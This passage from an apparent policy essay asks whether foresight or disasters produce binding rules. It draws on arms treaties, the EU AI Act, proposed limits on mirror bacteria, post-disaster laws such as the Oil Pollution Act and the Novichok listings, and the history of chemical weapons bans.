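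A remedy can be known for decades before regulators require it. The American aviation regulator did not require airliners to have protection against fuel-vapour explosions until 2008, about 40 years after the Boeing 747's designers considered it and 12 years after the loss of TWA Flight 800.

A shock can also add something that the prepared draft did not contain. The elixir deaths probably added the proof-of-safety requirement to the 1938 drug law. This counts against the strongest form of the view, which holds that events only lead to the adoption of rules already prepared.

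How useful a draft is depends on what is holding up the rule. In 1988, supporters of the oil bill had a text but lacked the votes, so they did not need another draft. After Three Mile Island, governments had no treaty text and little reason to write one. Preparation helps most when governments have begun to negotiate and would accept some limit but cannot agree how strict it should be, as with CFCs in 1985.

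## The view that foresight can produce binding rules without a disaster

People who argue that foresight can produce binding rules usually cite six arms control treaties from the second half of the twentieth century as counterexamples to the claim that governments act only after a disaster. They could also cite the 1899 Hague declaration against gas shells and the 1997 Oviedo Convention, which barred heritable changes to human genes 21 years before anyone was known to have made them.

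| Treaty | Signed or adopted | In force | What it bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | December 1959 | June 1961 | Military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica |
| Outer Space Treaty | January 1967 | October 1967 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space |
| Seabed Treaty | February 1971 | May 1972 | The same weapons on the ocean floor beyond 12 nautical miles from shore |
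| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | March 1975 | Developing, making and stockpiling germ and toxin weapons |
| ENMOD Convention | May 1977 | October 1978 | Hostile manipulation of nature with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | October 1995 | July 1998 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently |

The international lawyer Chesterman (2026) doubts that foresight can do much. He writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", and traces the United Nations to the Second World War and the International Atomic Energy Agency to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But his claim is about institutions, and the treaties in the table consist mostly of prohibitions. Major institutional change could require a crisis even if foresight can produce prohibitions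 without one.

### Looking for a hidden shock

The Antarctic Treaty is a good example of binding rules made without a disaster. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The dispute was a reason to settle the continent's status, but nobody had exploded a nuclear weapon there or announced a plan to. The success of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a joint research programme, brought the governments together. All twelve countries that signed the treaty had taken part, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Antarctic Treaty*, all of them thought the programme had gone well.

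The Outer Space Treaty is harder to classify. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* dates the first American proposal to early 1957, months before the alarm over the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet government, which was already testing its first intercontinental missile, rejected the proposals. Between 1960 and 1962 it would not agree to any deal on space unless the United States also gave up its foreign bases with shorter-range missiles. It dropped that demand after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, and by October the UN General Assembly had unanimously called on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, a request the Outer Space Treaty later made legally binding.

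In July 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific, called Starfish Prime, put out street lights in Hawaii and damaged several satellites. The Cuban missile crisis followed three months later. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* credits the crisis with renewing the UN's interest in a ban on weapons in orbit, while the State Department's history credits the test ban. Either way, the Soviets agreed only after a near miss. The treaty is a foresight rule because no weapon in orbit had hurt anyone, but it doesn't refute the view that governments need a scare before they act.

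The Seabed Treaty followed less of a scare. In 1966 an American bomber lost a hydrogen bomb off the Spanish coast, and the navy took 80 days to recover it, but that accident did not involve weapons fixed to the ocean floor. No state had put any there, but new undersea technology had raised the possibility, and the diplomats were acting on that.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best-known example of a ban that seems to come from foresight but followed a shock. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the US Army had been testing nerve gas from an aircraft. The scandal helped prompt a review, after which President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. But nerve gas is a chemical weapon, and the convention covers germs and toxins. The deaths drew attention to both chemical and biological weapons, and governments then banned the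 biological ones, on which they could agree. In 1968 Britain had proposed negotiating on the two separately because talks on chemical weapons were stuck.

A better reason to doubt that the convention is a foresight rule is that the harm had already occurred. Japan had used plague and cholera against Chinese civilians during the Second World War, three decades earlier, and many people died.

ENMOD clearly followed a shock. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to try to wash out North Vietnam's supply route, though the resulting harm was mostly mud. Journalists exposed the programme in 1971 and 1972, the Senate called for a treaty in 1973, and the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1975. The treaty addressed the same kind of hazard as the scandal and originated in the Senate's reaction to it.

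The ban on blinding lasers is probably the best case for foresight, because it came before any mass blinding. The International Committee of the Red Cross held expert meetings on the weapons from 1989 and described what sudden, incurable blindness would do to soldiers. Campaigners were alarmed because, in 1995, a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale and the US Army was close to producing a laser that could damage eyes.

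The rules on Antarctica, the seabed and blinding lasers were therefore made without a disaster, which is enough to refute the claim that only disasters produce binding rules. Fear of nuclear war did lie behind every arms treaty of the period, but Hiroshima can't explain why governments banned nuclear weapons on the seabed in 1971 and still allowed them in submarines.

### The argument that advance bans are cheap bans

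A more damaging objection is that these bans, though they came before any disaster, required states to give up little. In 1963, when the Soviet Union offered to ban nuclear weapons in orbit, the American ambassador replied that the United States had no intention of putting any there. An orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times, and a missile on the ground is easier to maintain and control. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty did not ban ground-based missiles, although they fly through space on their way to a target.

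The exceptions in other treaties show what governments valued. The Soviet draft of the Seabed Treaty would have banned all military uses of the ocean floor. The United States, which had listening devices there to track submarines, wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction, and the final treaty adopted that narrower ban. ENMOD's threshold may even allow the cloud seeding that prompted the treaty, since the negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season.

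A list of successful treaties leaves out cases like autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The lack of a binding rule on them is what the objection would predict for a useful weapon. A UN expert called for a moratorium in 2013, and a group of government experts has met annually since 2017. Chesterman observes that the more able states are to deploy such weapons, the less willing they have tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reports that Russia was holding up the talks in November 2026, close to their deadline. The talks take place under the same convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers, so the forum can't explain why lasers were banned and autonomous weapons haven't been.

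A simple model illustrates the argument. Suppose a government would gain *v* from having a weapon and lose *h* if its rivals had it, and expects a treaty to restrain those rivals with probability *p*. It should sign if *p* × *h* is greater than *v*. If *h* is 12 and *p* is 0.7, the expected benefit of a ban is 8.4. A government that already has the weapon, with trained units and factories that depend on it, might put *v* at 10 and refuse, even though it might have put *v* at 3 and signed ten years earlier.

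States may give up little when they sign a ban because the weapon is useless to everyone, in which case the ban changes nothing. Or the weapon's usefulness may not be apparent yet, in which case the ban gets states to give it up while that is still easy. Defenders of foresight need this reply, which is close to a dilemma that Chesterman takes from the technology scholar David Collingridge, in which acting early is easy but one knows little about the risks, while waiting brings knowledge but makes acting harder.

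The two readings imply different behavior after the treaty was signed, because no state would later want a useless weapon. The Soviet Union did want something close to an orbital bomb. In the late 1960s it tested and deployed a missile that entered orbit and came down before completing a full circuit. The American government decided that this did not violate the treaty. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Russia denied it, and then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The ban required states to give up little in 1967, but it may now require at least one of them to give up something it wants.

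The laser protocol required some sacrifice even at the start. The Pentagon cancelled its army laser in the autumn of 1995, around the time of the negotiations. But the armed forces kept laser range-finders and lasers for disabling sensors, so they gave up only one use of the technology. The United States also had a working biological arsenal to destroy, though Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable and nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. Both bans required more sacrifice than the objection implies, but neither took away a weapon that a major power considered essential.

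### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a different kind of test because companies bear most of its cost. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before any AI catastrophe. The draft banned a few practices and put duties on the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Some of the more ordinary harms it addressed had already happened. In the Netherlands, the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores, and the government had resigned over the affair in January 2021.

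The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Those came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT was an unusual example of what Birkland calls a potential focusing event. It was sudden, and officials learned of it when the public did, but it was a popular product that had injured hardly anyone. Legislators were alarmed by how the technology might develop. They added duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

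Chesterman sees the hurried additions as a sign of how hard it is to legislate deliberately for an accelerating technology. The additions also show the value of having a bill under way. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, 19 months after ChatGPT appeared. The US Congress had held hearings on the same subject but had no bill as far along, and by then it had passed nothing comparable.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provisions on systemic risk are therefore rules based on foresight that a regulator can now enforce.

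The EU's AI Act partly fits the objection that foresight produces binding rules only when governments have little to lose. It exempts military and national security uses, and because most of the companies with the largest models are American or Chinese, Europe was largely regulating other countries' industries. But France and Germany had start-ups to protect, and in November 2023 they and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead of binding rules on the underlying models. They lost on the main point, and the final Act included binding rules for those models.

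### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria have not been banned, even though a ban would mean giving up little, so a small sacrifice is not enough to produce one. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and every known organism uses right-handed sugars and almost exclusively left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. According to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria might miss a mirror bacterium because they evolved to recognise natural microbes. Most antibiotics would probably fail too, and it would likely be impossible to protect every species that the bacteria might infect.

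In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries set out the risks of mirror organisms in the journal *Science* and urged that nobody create them without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. One of the scientists, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. Nobody has made one yet, and Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could become possible in ten to 30 years. The WHO sees few benefits beyond scientific curiosity, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living organism.

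Many calls for limits followed. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* mentions an appeal that participants signed at a 2025 biotechnology conference in Asilomar, California, and a recommendation by UNESCO's bioethics committee for a worldwide moratorium. Neither the appeal nor the recommendation is legally binding.

The closest thing to a binding limit is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued by the U.S. Government on 20 July. It forbids federal funding for several kinds of dangerous research, including, in a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. An institution that fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose its grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Because the limit is a condition of funding, laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. According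 to another footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a statute. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed guidance. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Even that footnote came only partly from foresight. The policy is mainly about gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens dangerous new properties, and Huxiu notes that worry about such work grew after COVID-19. The pandemic contributed a lot to the policy, and the mirror-life scientists had their warning ready by the time it was written.

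Two years is short compared with the decade that passed between the first American proposal on space weapons and the treaty. But the delay suggests that asking little of governments removes an obstacle without giving any of them a reason to hurry. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Adam Day of the United Nations University made a similar point at a debate in Geneva, where he said the problem is policy lag and not a failure to anticipate.

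Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. Some would draw it at the mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a mirror cell build its own proteins. An earlier line would be safer, but it would also restrict more research on mirror molecules, some of which could become drugs. A ban on only the last step before a living organism would restrict the least research, but it would also be the most likely to come too late.

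### What these rules share, and how well states have kept them

The treaties that governments adopted in advance are narrow, each covering a place or one type of weapon. At the time, few people's jobs or budgets depended on what they banned. Most also provided few ways to check compliance, and Chesterman's point about institutions is strongest here. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties inspect one another's stations, but it had no permanent secretariat until 2004. The Outer Space Treaty has no means of verifying what is in orbit, which the United States accepted because it thought its own tracking systems were good enough. The AI Act is the exception, perhaps because the EU already had a Commission that could check compliance.

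The apparently good record of compliance is weak evidence that the treaties worked. There are no known nuclear explosions in Antarctica and no known nuclear weapons on the seabed, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war. But suppose there was a 95 per cent chance that the seabed would have stayed free of nuclear weapons without a treaty, and a 99 per cent chance with one. Finding it free of them would then favour the view that the treaty mattered by a ratio of only 99 to 95. The laser protocol is better evidence, because two countries had the hardware and at least one of them stopped.

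The Biological Weapons Convention faced the hardest test and failed badly. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents, yet after signing it secretly expanded its germ weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. A germ weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory from outside, and the convention gave nobody the right to go in and check. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention still has no independent inspection body, although 189 countries have joined it.

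## The view that rules made in a crisis fit the last disaster and miss the next

Critics of crisis law-making mostly accept that disasters lead to binding rules, but they think the rules are often poor. They argue that a legislature acting in the months after a disaster tends to guard against a repeat of it, and that the next disaster happens some other way.

### How a crisis narrows a rule

After a disaster, investigators reconstruct the chain of events that caused it in detail but learn much less about other paths to catastrophe. Legislators then write provisions that would have broken that chain, because those are the easiest to explain and defend. One of the laws Japan passed after the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway has the word "sarin" in its title. The policy window often closes before anyone turns to related hazards. The new rule also needs staff and money, which may come from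 offices that were working on something else.

Some investigators have warned about the first of these steps. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up after an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, wrote that blaming one misstep or one bad actor would encourage the complacency that had led to the accident. It quoted the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*: "complex systems almost always fail in complex ways".

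If a catastrophe can happen in ten equally likely ways, a rule that blocks only the way it last happened removes 10 per cent of the risk. But if the agency neglects the other nine because it is enforcing this rule, and each becomes 15 per cent more likely, the total risk rises by 3.5 per cent (9 × 1.15 = 10.35, against 10 before).

Assuming that all paths to disaster are equally likely favours the critics, though. A disaster that happens in a particular way is some evidence that this way was likely. If one path carries half the risk and five others carry a tenth each, the path behind the first disaster will on average carry 30 per cent of the risk (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²), compared with 17 per cent for a path picked at random. Legislators are therefore right to give the last disaster extra weight. The critics have a better case where the hazard is changing quickly, because past disasters are then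 weaker evidence of which path is most likely.

### September 11, FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps American states and cities prepare for disasters and recover from them. Under James Lee Witt, who ran it from 1993, it shifted its focus from Cold War civil defence to mitigation, or limiting damage in advance, for example by removing buildings from floodplains. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and gave its preparedness work to a separate office there.

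Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that nothing about the September 11 attacks called for moving FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security. The emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had coped reasonably well. The serious failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control, but the FBI and the CIA, which were better placed to prevent another attack, stayed outside the department. FEMA had less political weight and could not resist the move.

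Federal grants then paid for local emergency services to buy equipment to respond to chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Planners who had prepared for all hazards together now worked within a framework built around terrorism. The resulting national response plan was months old when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. In 2006 Congress returned preparedness work to FEMA, but three years after the storm Birkland thought the opportunity for major change had passed.

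Birkland is cautious about blaming this on September 11. FEMA was already in decline before the attacks, as the Bush administration had scrapped Project Impact, Witt's programme of local partnerships for mitigation. Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency, and officials in New Orleans failed to carry out the city's own emergency plan. The reorganisation probably made the response worse, but nobody can say by how much. The case is also evidence for only one part of the critics' argument, the loss of resources for other hazards, because the law reorganised agencies and did not restrain a technology.

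### Tankers and the *Deepwater Horizon*

The Oil Pollution Act is a closer test of this view. Its double-hull rule for tankers could not help with a leaking well. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling in 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana, killed 11 workers. The well below it released more than four million barrels of oil, at least 15 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled.

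The national commission concluded that laws, technology and industry practice had all fallen behind the risks of drilling in deep water. Crews fought the oil with the same floating barriers, chemical dispersants and skimmers used in Alaska 21 years earlier. Part of the explanation is that drilling had moved into deep water, which the commission's staff paper *A Brief History of Offshore Oil Drilling* describes as a relatively recent development. But even without predicting that move, lawmakers in 1990 could have known that wells could blow out, because Ixtoc I had done so in 1979.

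They also addressed wells to some extent. According to a summary of the act on the website PolicyRisk, offshore facilities as well as ships must have spill response plans, and the company responsible is liable whether or not it was at fault. A column in the trade magazine Offshore Engineer is too generous in calling the act one of the best-crafted environmental laws of modern times and arguing that it worked well in 2010. The act capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, while the commission put the economic losses at tens of billions. BP, which operated the well, agreed to pay more than the cap. BP's response plan for the Gulf, which federal regulators had approved, listed walruses among the animals to protect, although they do not live there.

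The criticism therefore holds for the act's prevention rules, which dealt mainly with ships. Its general planning and liability provisions did apply to the well, but they fell short because the liability cap was too low and officials had not checked the plans properly. A broader law would also have needed better enforcement.

### Rules by list and rules by purpose

Drafters can reduce the risk of missing the next disaster by restricting purposes instead of listing particular substances. A list is easy to apply because a customs officer or factory manager can look up a substance without guessing its intended use, but it covers only what its drafters knew about and were willing to name. A rule based on purpose also covers substances not yet invented, but someone has to show what the owner intends to do with them.

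The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses both methods. It bans any toxic chemical or ingredient for making one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Under this rule, called the general purpose criterion, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to treat drinking water, but an army that puts chlorine in shells has a chemical weapon. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* traces the criterion to technical committees of the League of Nations, whose work led to the first complete version in a draft treaty for the disarmament conference of 1932–34. By then the First World War had shown how easily armies could get around the more specific Hague declaration of 1899.

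The convention's three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors must monitor. Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls, contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. When the treaty opened for signature, Schedule 1 did not include the Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War.

Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), they left the agents out because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and alerting other states to a new class of weapon. The gap was therefore deliberate, not the result of hasty drafting or of thinking only about the last war.

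In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived. That summer Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia responded with its own proposal. The convention's members adopted both in November 2019, after Russia dropped one disputed group of chemicals. This was the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997. A note by the OPCW (2019), which implements the convention, gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes would take effect, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

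The new entries covered far more than the poison used in Salisbury. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, estimates that the joint proposal covered about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting some variants. But Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that related agents were still missing from the list. On 20 August, 74 days after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight. The OPCW (2020) reported that the agent in his blood and urine resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

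The listing covered the poison used in the last attack and missed the one used in the next, but the omission affected only declarations and inspections, because the general purpose criterion already banned both poisons. Listing the second agent probably would not have protected Navalny either, since a government planning a secret poisoning is unlikely to declare the poison. Even for the listed agents, states did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated.

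The broader ban has been hard to enforce. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used the convention's formal procedure to question Russia about Navalny. Kelle writes that Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address the questions. The states did not request a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool for checking a suspected breach.

Alexei Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) says poisoning was highly likely the cause of death, while Russia has maintained that he died naturally. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The convention's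 ban does not depend on the schedules, so the five governments could still report a breach, as the German Federal Foreign Office's version of the statement (2026) records. In March 2026, Germany's deputy representative to the OPCW again asked Russia for answers there (*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, 2026).

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many companies that make DNA to order screen each order, largely under voluntary guidelines. This screening relies heavily on comparing orders with lists of known sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could get around some of these checks. Such tools can redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence looks much less like the original, but the protein might still work in the same way. The researchers did this only on computers,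 without making the proteins.

They alerted the makers of the screening software before publishing. After updates, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The researchers found and mostly closed this gap before anyone was known to have exploited it, whereas the treaty's members added the Novichoks only after an attack. Updating software is also much easier than getting 193 governments to agree on a new schedule.

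An update still covers only the kinds of redesign that somebody has thought to test. Screening that followed the general purpose criterion more closely would mean predicting what a sequence does, even if it looks unfamiliar, and checking who wants it and why. Those predictions are still imperfect, and customers can lie, so companies have good reason to keep their lists and add these checks.

### Why a narrow rule may still be worth having

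Defenders of crisis rules reply that a narrow rule may be the only one that can pass. The oil bill had failed repeatedly, and strict new drilling safety rules would have given the oil industry another reason to fight it. The Novichok negotiations are a more direct example. In February 2019 the OPCW's executive council rejected Russia's package of five groups of chemicals because members could not agree on one group. The other four passed after Russia dropped that group.

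A narrow rule can also become broader. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes how this happened to American disaster law. In 1950 Congress replaced separate relief packages for each disaster with a general law. It added flood insurance in 1968 and, partly because of earthquakes in Alaska and California, earthquake research in 1977. In 2000 it created the first programme to fund mitigation of all natural hazards before a disaster struck. The broadening took half a century, and Birkland thinks many of the gains were lost when attention moved to terrorism.

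Treaties often do not change at all. In *Checking for Updates*, Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) studied 371 environmental agreements that three or more states concluded between 1945 and 2015. By 2015, governments had formally amended or added to only 38 per cent of them. They had not changed ENMOD, one of the agreements in the study, although new techniques for manipulating the environment have appeared since 1977.

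In a statistical model of the time between treaty changes, treaties with explicit provisions for amendments or additions changed at about twice the rate of the others, after adjusting for differences such as subject and number of members. A regular meeting of member states also seemed to help, but the effect was clear only in analyses that excluded extreme cases or treated amendments and protocols separately. The agreement with the most changes, the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, does not set up such a meeting, but it is only a partial exception because governments amend it through a committee of the International Maritime Organization. Committees of scientists and other outsiders had no clear effect, even though they are supposed to help governments notice when a treaty is out of date.

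Membership was more strongly and consistently associated with change than these design features were. Governments revised treaties more often when some signatories had failed to ratify or new countries had joined. For example, China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol without financial help for developing countries, and in 1990 its members added a fund to provide it.

Governments that already expect to revise a treaty are more likely to include an amendment clause, so these results do not prove that the clause makes a treaty adaptable. Laurens and colleagues also did not assess whether the changes closed any gaps, and their model did not include disasters, so it cannot show how many revisions needed another shock. The Chemical Weapons Convention had an amendment procedure and a yearly conference from 1997, but its members did not change the schedules until after the Salisbury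 attack.

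## Chlorine at Ypres and the road to the chemical weapons treaties

Governments had banned gas shells almost 16 years before German chlorine choked soldiers at Ypres in 1915, and after the attack they took another ten years to agree on a wider ban. These dates fit badly with the history as many people tell it, in which the public recoiled from the attack and governments then banned gas. The historian Christopher Capozzola gave MIT News a more careful version, in which gas became the key symbol of the First World War's brutality and efforts to restrict it followed.

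### A ban on a weapon nobody had

In 1899, 26 states met at The Hague for a peace conference that failed in its main aim of limiting armies and armaments but produced three declarations on new weapons. In one, the parties agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). That declaration took effect in September 1900, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*.

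This was a foresight rule, since no army had such shells. The political scientist Richard Price, who wrote a history of the taboo against chemical weapons, calls it "almost a throwaway" in BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, because the delegates were giving up something none of them had. They still argued about it, although the same conference banned poison without discussion, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), a study based on the League of Nations archives. Delegates thought of poison as old and natural, and of asphyxiating gas as a product of modern industry that might be no crueller than other weapons. The American naval delegate added that an untested weapon might prove decisive. The United States refused to sign. Britain held back because the declaration lacked consensus, and joined only in 1907.

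The declaration covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas. It bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed if a non-party joined the fighting. The United States, which was not a party, entered the First World War in April 1917, so by then at the latest the declaration no longer applied to that war.

### The attack and the imitation

Both sides had tried irritant gases before Ypres. *Gas Warfare* (2016), from 1914-1918-online, describes French rifle grenades filled with tear gas in August 1914, and German shells fired at the British that October and at the Russians in January 1915. None had much effect.

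On 22 April 1915 German soldiers, directed by the chemist Fritz Haber, opened the valves of cylinders near Ypres in Belgium and let the wind carry chlorine over the Allied trenches. Rickard (2007), in *22 April 1915*, counts 6,000 cylinders and says the gas opened a gap of 8,000 yards, or about seven kilometres, in the French lines. Estimates of the amount of chlorine range from 150 tons to 160 tons, the figure given in the Canadian War Museum's *The Second Battle of Ypres and the first chlorine gas attack* (2015). The Germans had not expected such success and had not prepared to exploit the gap, which Canadian and British troops closed.

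The Hague declaration covered only projectiles, and the chlorine at Ypres came from cylinders, so the attack defeated the declaration's purpose without clearly breaking its wording. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018), both sides later claimed that their gas shells were not covered either, since spreading gas was not their "sole object" if shell fragments could also injure soldiers.

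The attack had most of the features of a focusing event, but governments first responded by copying it. British troops released chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres, using Haber's method. The old ban may have slowed the French a little. Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) cites a French official's claim that the army held back its more poisonous shells until Germany had fired comparable ones, although Price warns that such post-war accounts should be treated with caution. France allowed phosgene, a more lethal gas than chlorine, in February 1916, when its position at Verdun looked critical.

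By the end of the war, armies had used 124,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, causing about a million casualties, including 90,000 deaths, according to the Carnegie Council. Unlike an oil spill or a reactor accident, an effective weapon gives the enemy a strong reason to adopt it. The warring states also had no forum for negotiating a ban. When the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed against gas in February 1918, both sides questioned its motives. By then, Zanders writes, soldiers at the front saw gas as just another nuisance, like rain, rats and shelling.

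### A ban for Germany, and almost a licence for everyone else

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, forbade Germany to make or import poison gas. Zanders calls its gas provisions the first unqualified legal ban on possessing, making or importing chemical weapons. The victors, however, kept their own programmes, and their interest in the provisions was partly commercial. Britain wanted the treaty to force German companies to reveal their manufacturing processes, but President Woodrow Wilson resisted because he suspected that the Europeans were seeking an economic advantage.

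The treaty still helped those who wanted a general ban. It stated that the use of gas was already prohibited and presented Germany's disarmament as a first step towards limits on all nations. Smaller members of the League of Nations could therefore ask why only Germany should give up gas. The League's military advisers answered in 1920 that gas was cruel, but no crueller than certain other methods of war if used only against combatants. Other delegates objected that the League existed to abolish war and should not waste time regulating it.

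The Washington Naval Conference opened in November 1921. A committee of experts from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan reported to it on 6 January 1922 that no nation could risk giving up gas if an unscrupulous enemy might break the agreement. The committee added that nobody could stop research into new gases or restrict the manufacture of chemicals with growing peacetime uses. It concluded that the only practicable limit was to ban gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians, while armies and navies would remain legitimate targets.

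Supporters of gas could quote reassuring figures. Britain officially recorded 180,983 gassed soldiers, of whom 6,062, about 3 per cent, died. An American magazine later put the death rate for soldiers wounded by bullets or shrapnel at 24 per cent. Zanders notes that records declassified much later showed the official gas statistics left out whole categories of casualties. But in 1922, nearly seven years after Ypres, the experts who knew most about gas were proposing to legalise it.

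Politicians overruled them. The American delegation's advisory committee, drawn from prominent civic organisations, called for a complete ban on chemical warfare. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, then drafted a ban on use that cited both the Versailles treaty and the earlier Hague agreements. The New York Review of Books mentions a 1922 poll in which Americans almost unanimously supported an international ban.

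All five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and four ratified it. France did not, because it objected to the treaty's separate restrictions on submarine warfare, so the gas ban never entered into force. Five Central American states copied the substance of the ban into a regional convention that took effect in November 1924, but none of them was a chemical power.

### How an arms-trade conference produced the Geneva Protocol

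The next opportunity came in May 1925, when delegations from 44 states met in Geneva to negotiate a convention on the arms trade. The League had convened the talks, and its members had worked hard to persuade the United States, a non-member, to attend. Theodore Burton, the head of the US delegation, proposed that the convention ban exports of poison gas intended for war.

The proposal ran into what people now call the dual-use problem, because the same chemicals serve industry and war. The delegates had separated military rifles from hunting weapons by listing them in categories, but chemists were discovering new compounds too quickly for a list to work. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) reprints the expert advice the delegates received. André Mayer of the Collège de France said there was very little difference between making medicines and making the harmful substances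 used in war. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University warned that chemical factories could switch to weapons "almost overnight". Farmers were already using some chemicals first made for the war. A French colonel concluded that a treaty might at best stop exports of certain filled shells.

An export ban would also have been unfair, because countries with a chemical industry could have made their own gas while the rest could not have bought any. The lawyers couldn't agree that international law already prohibited gas. The Versailles treaty's ban on manufacture applied only to Germany, and the Washington treaty was not in force.

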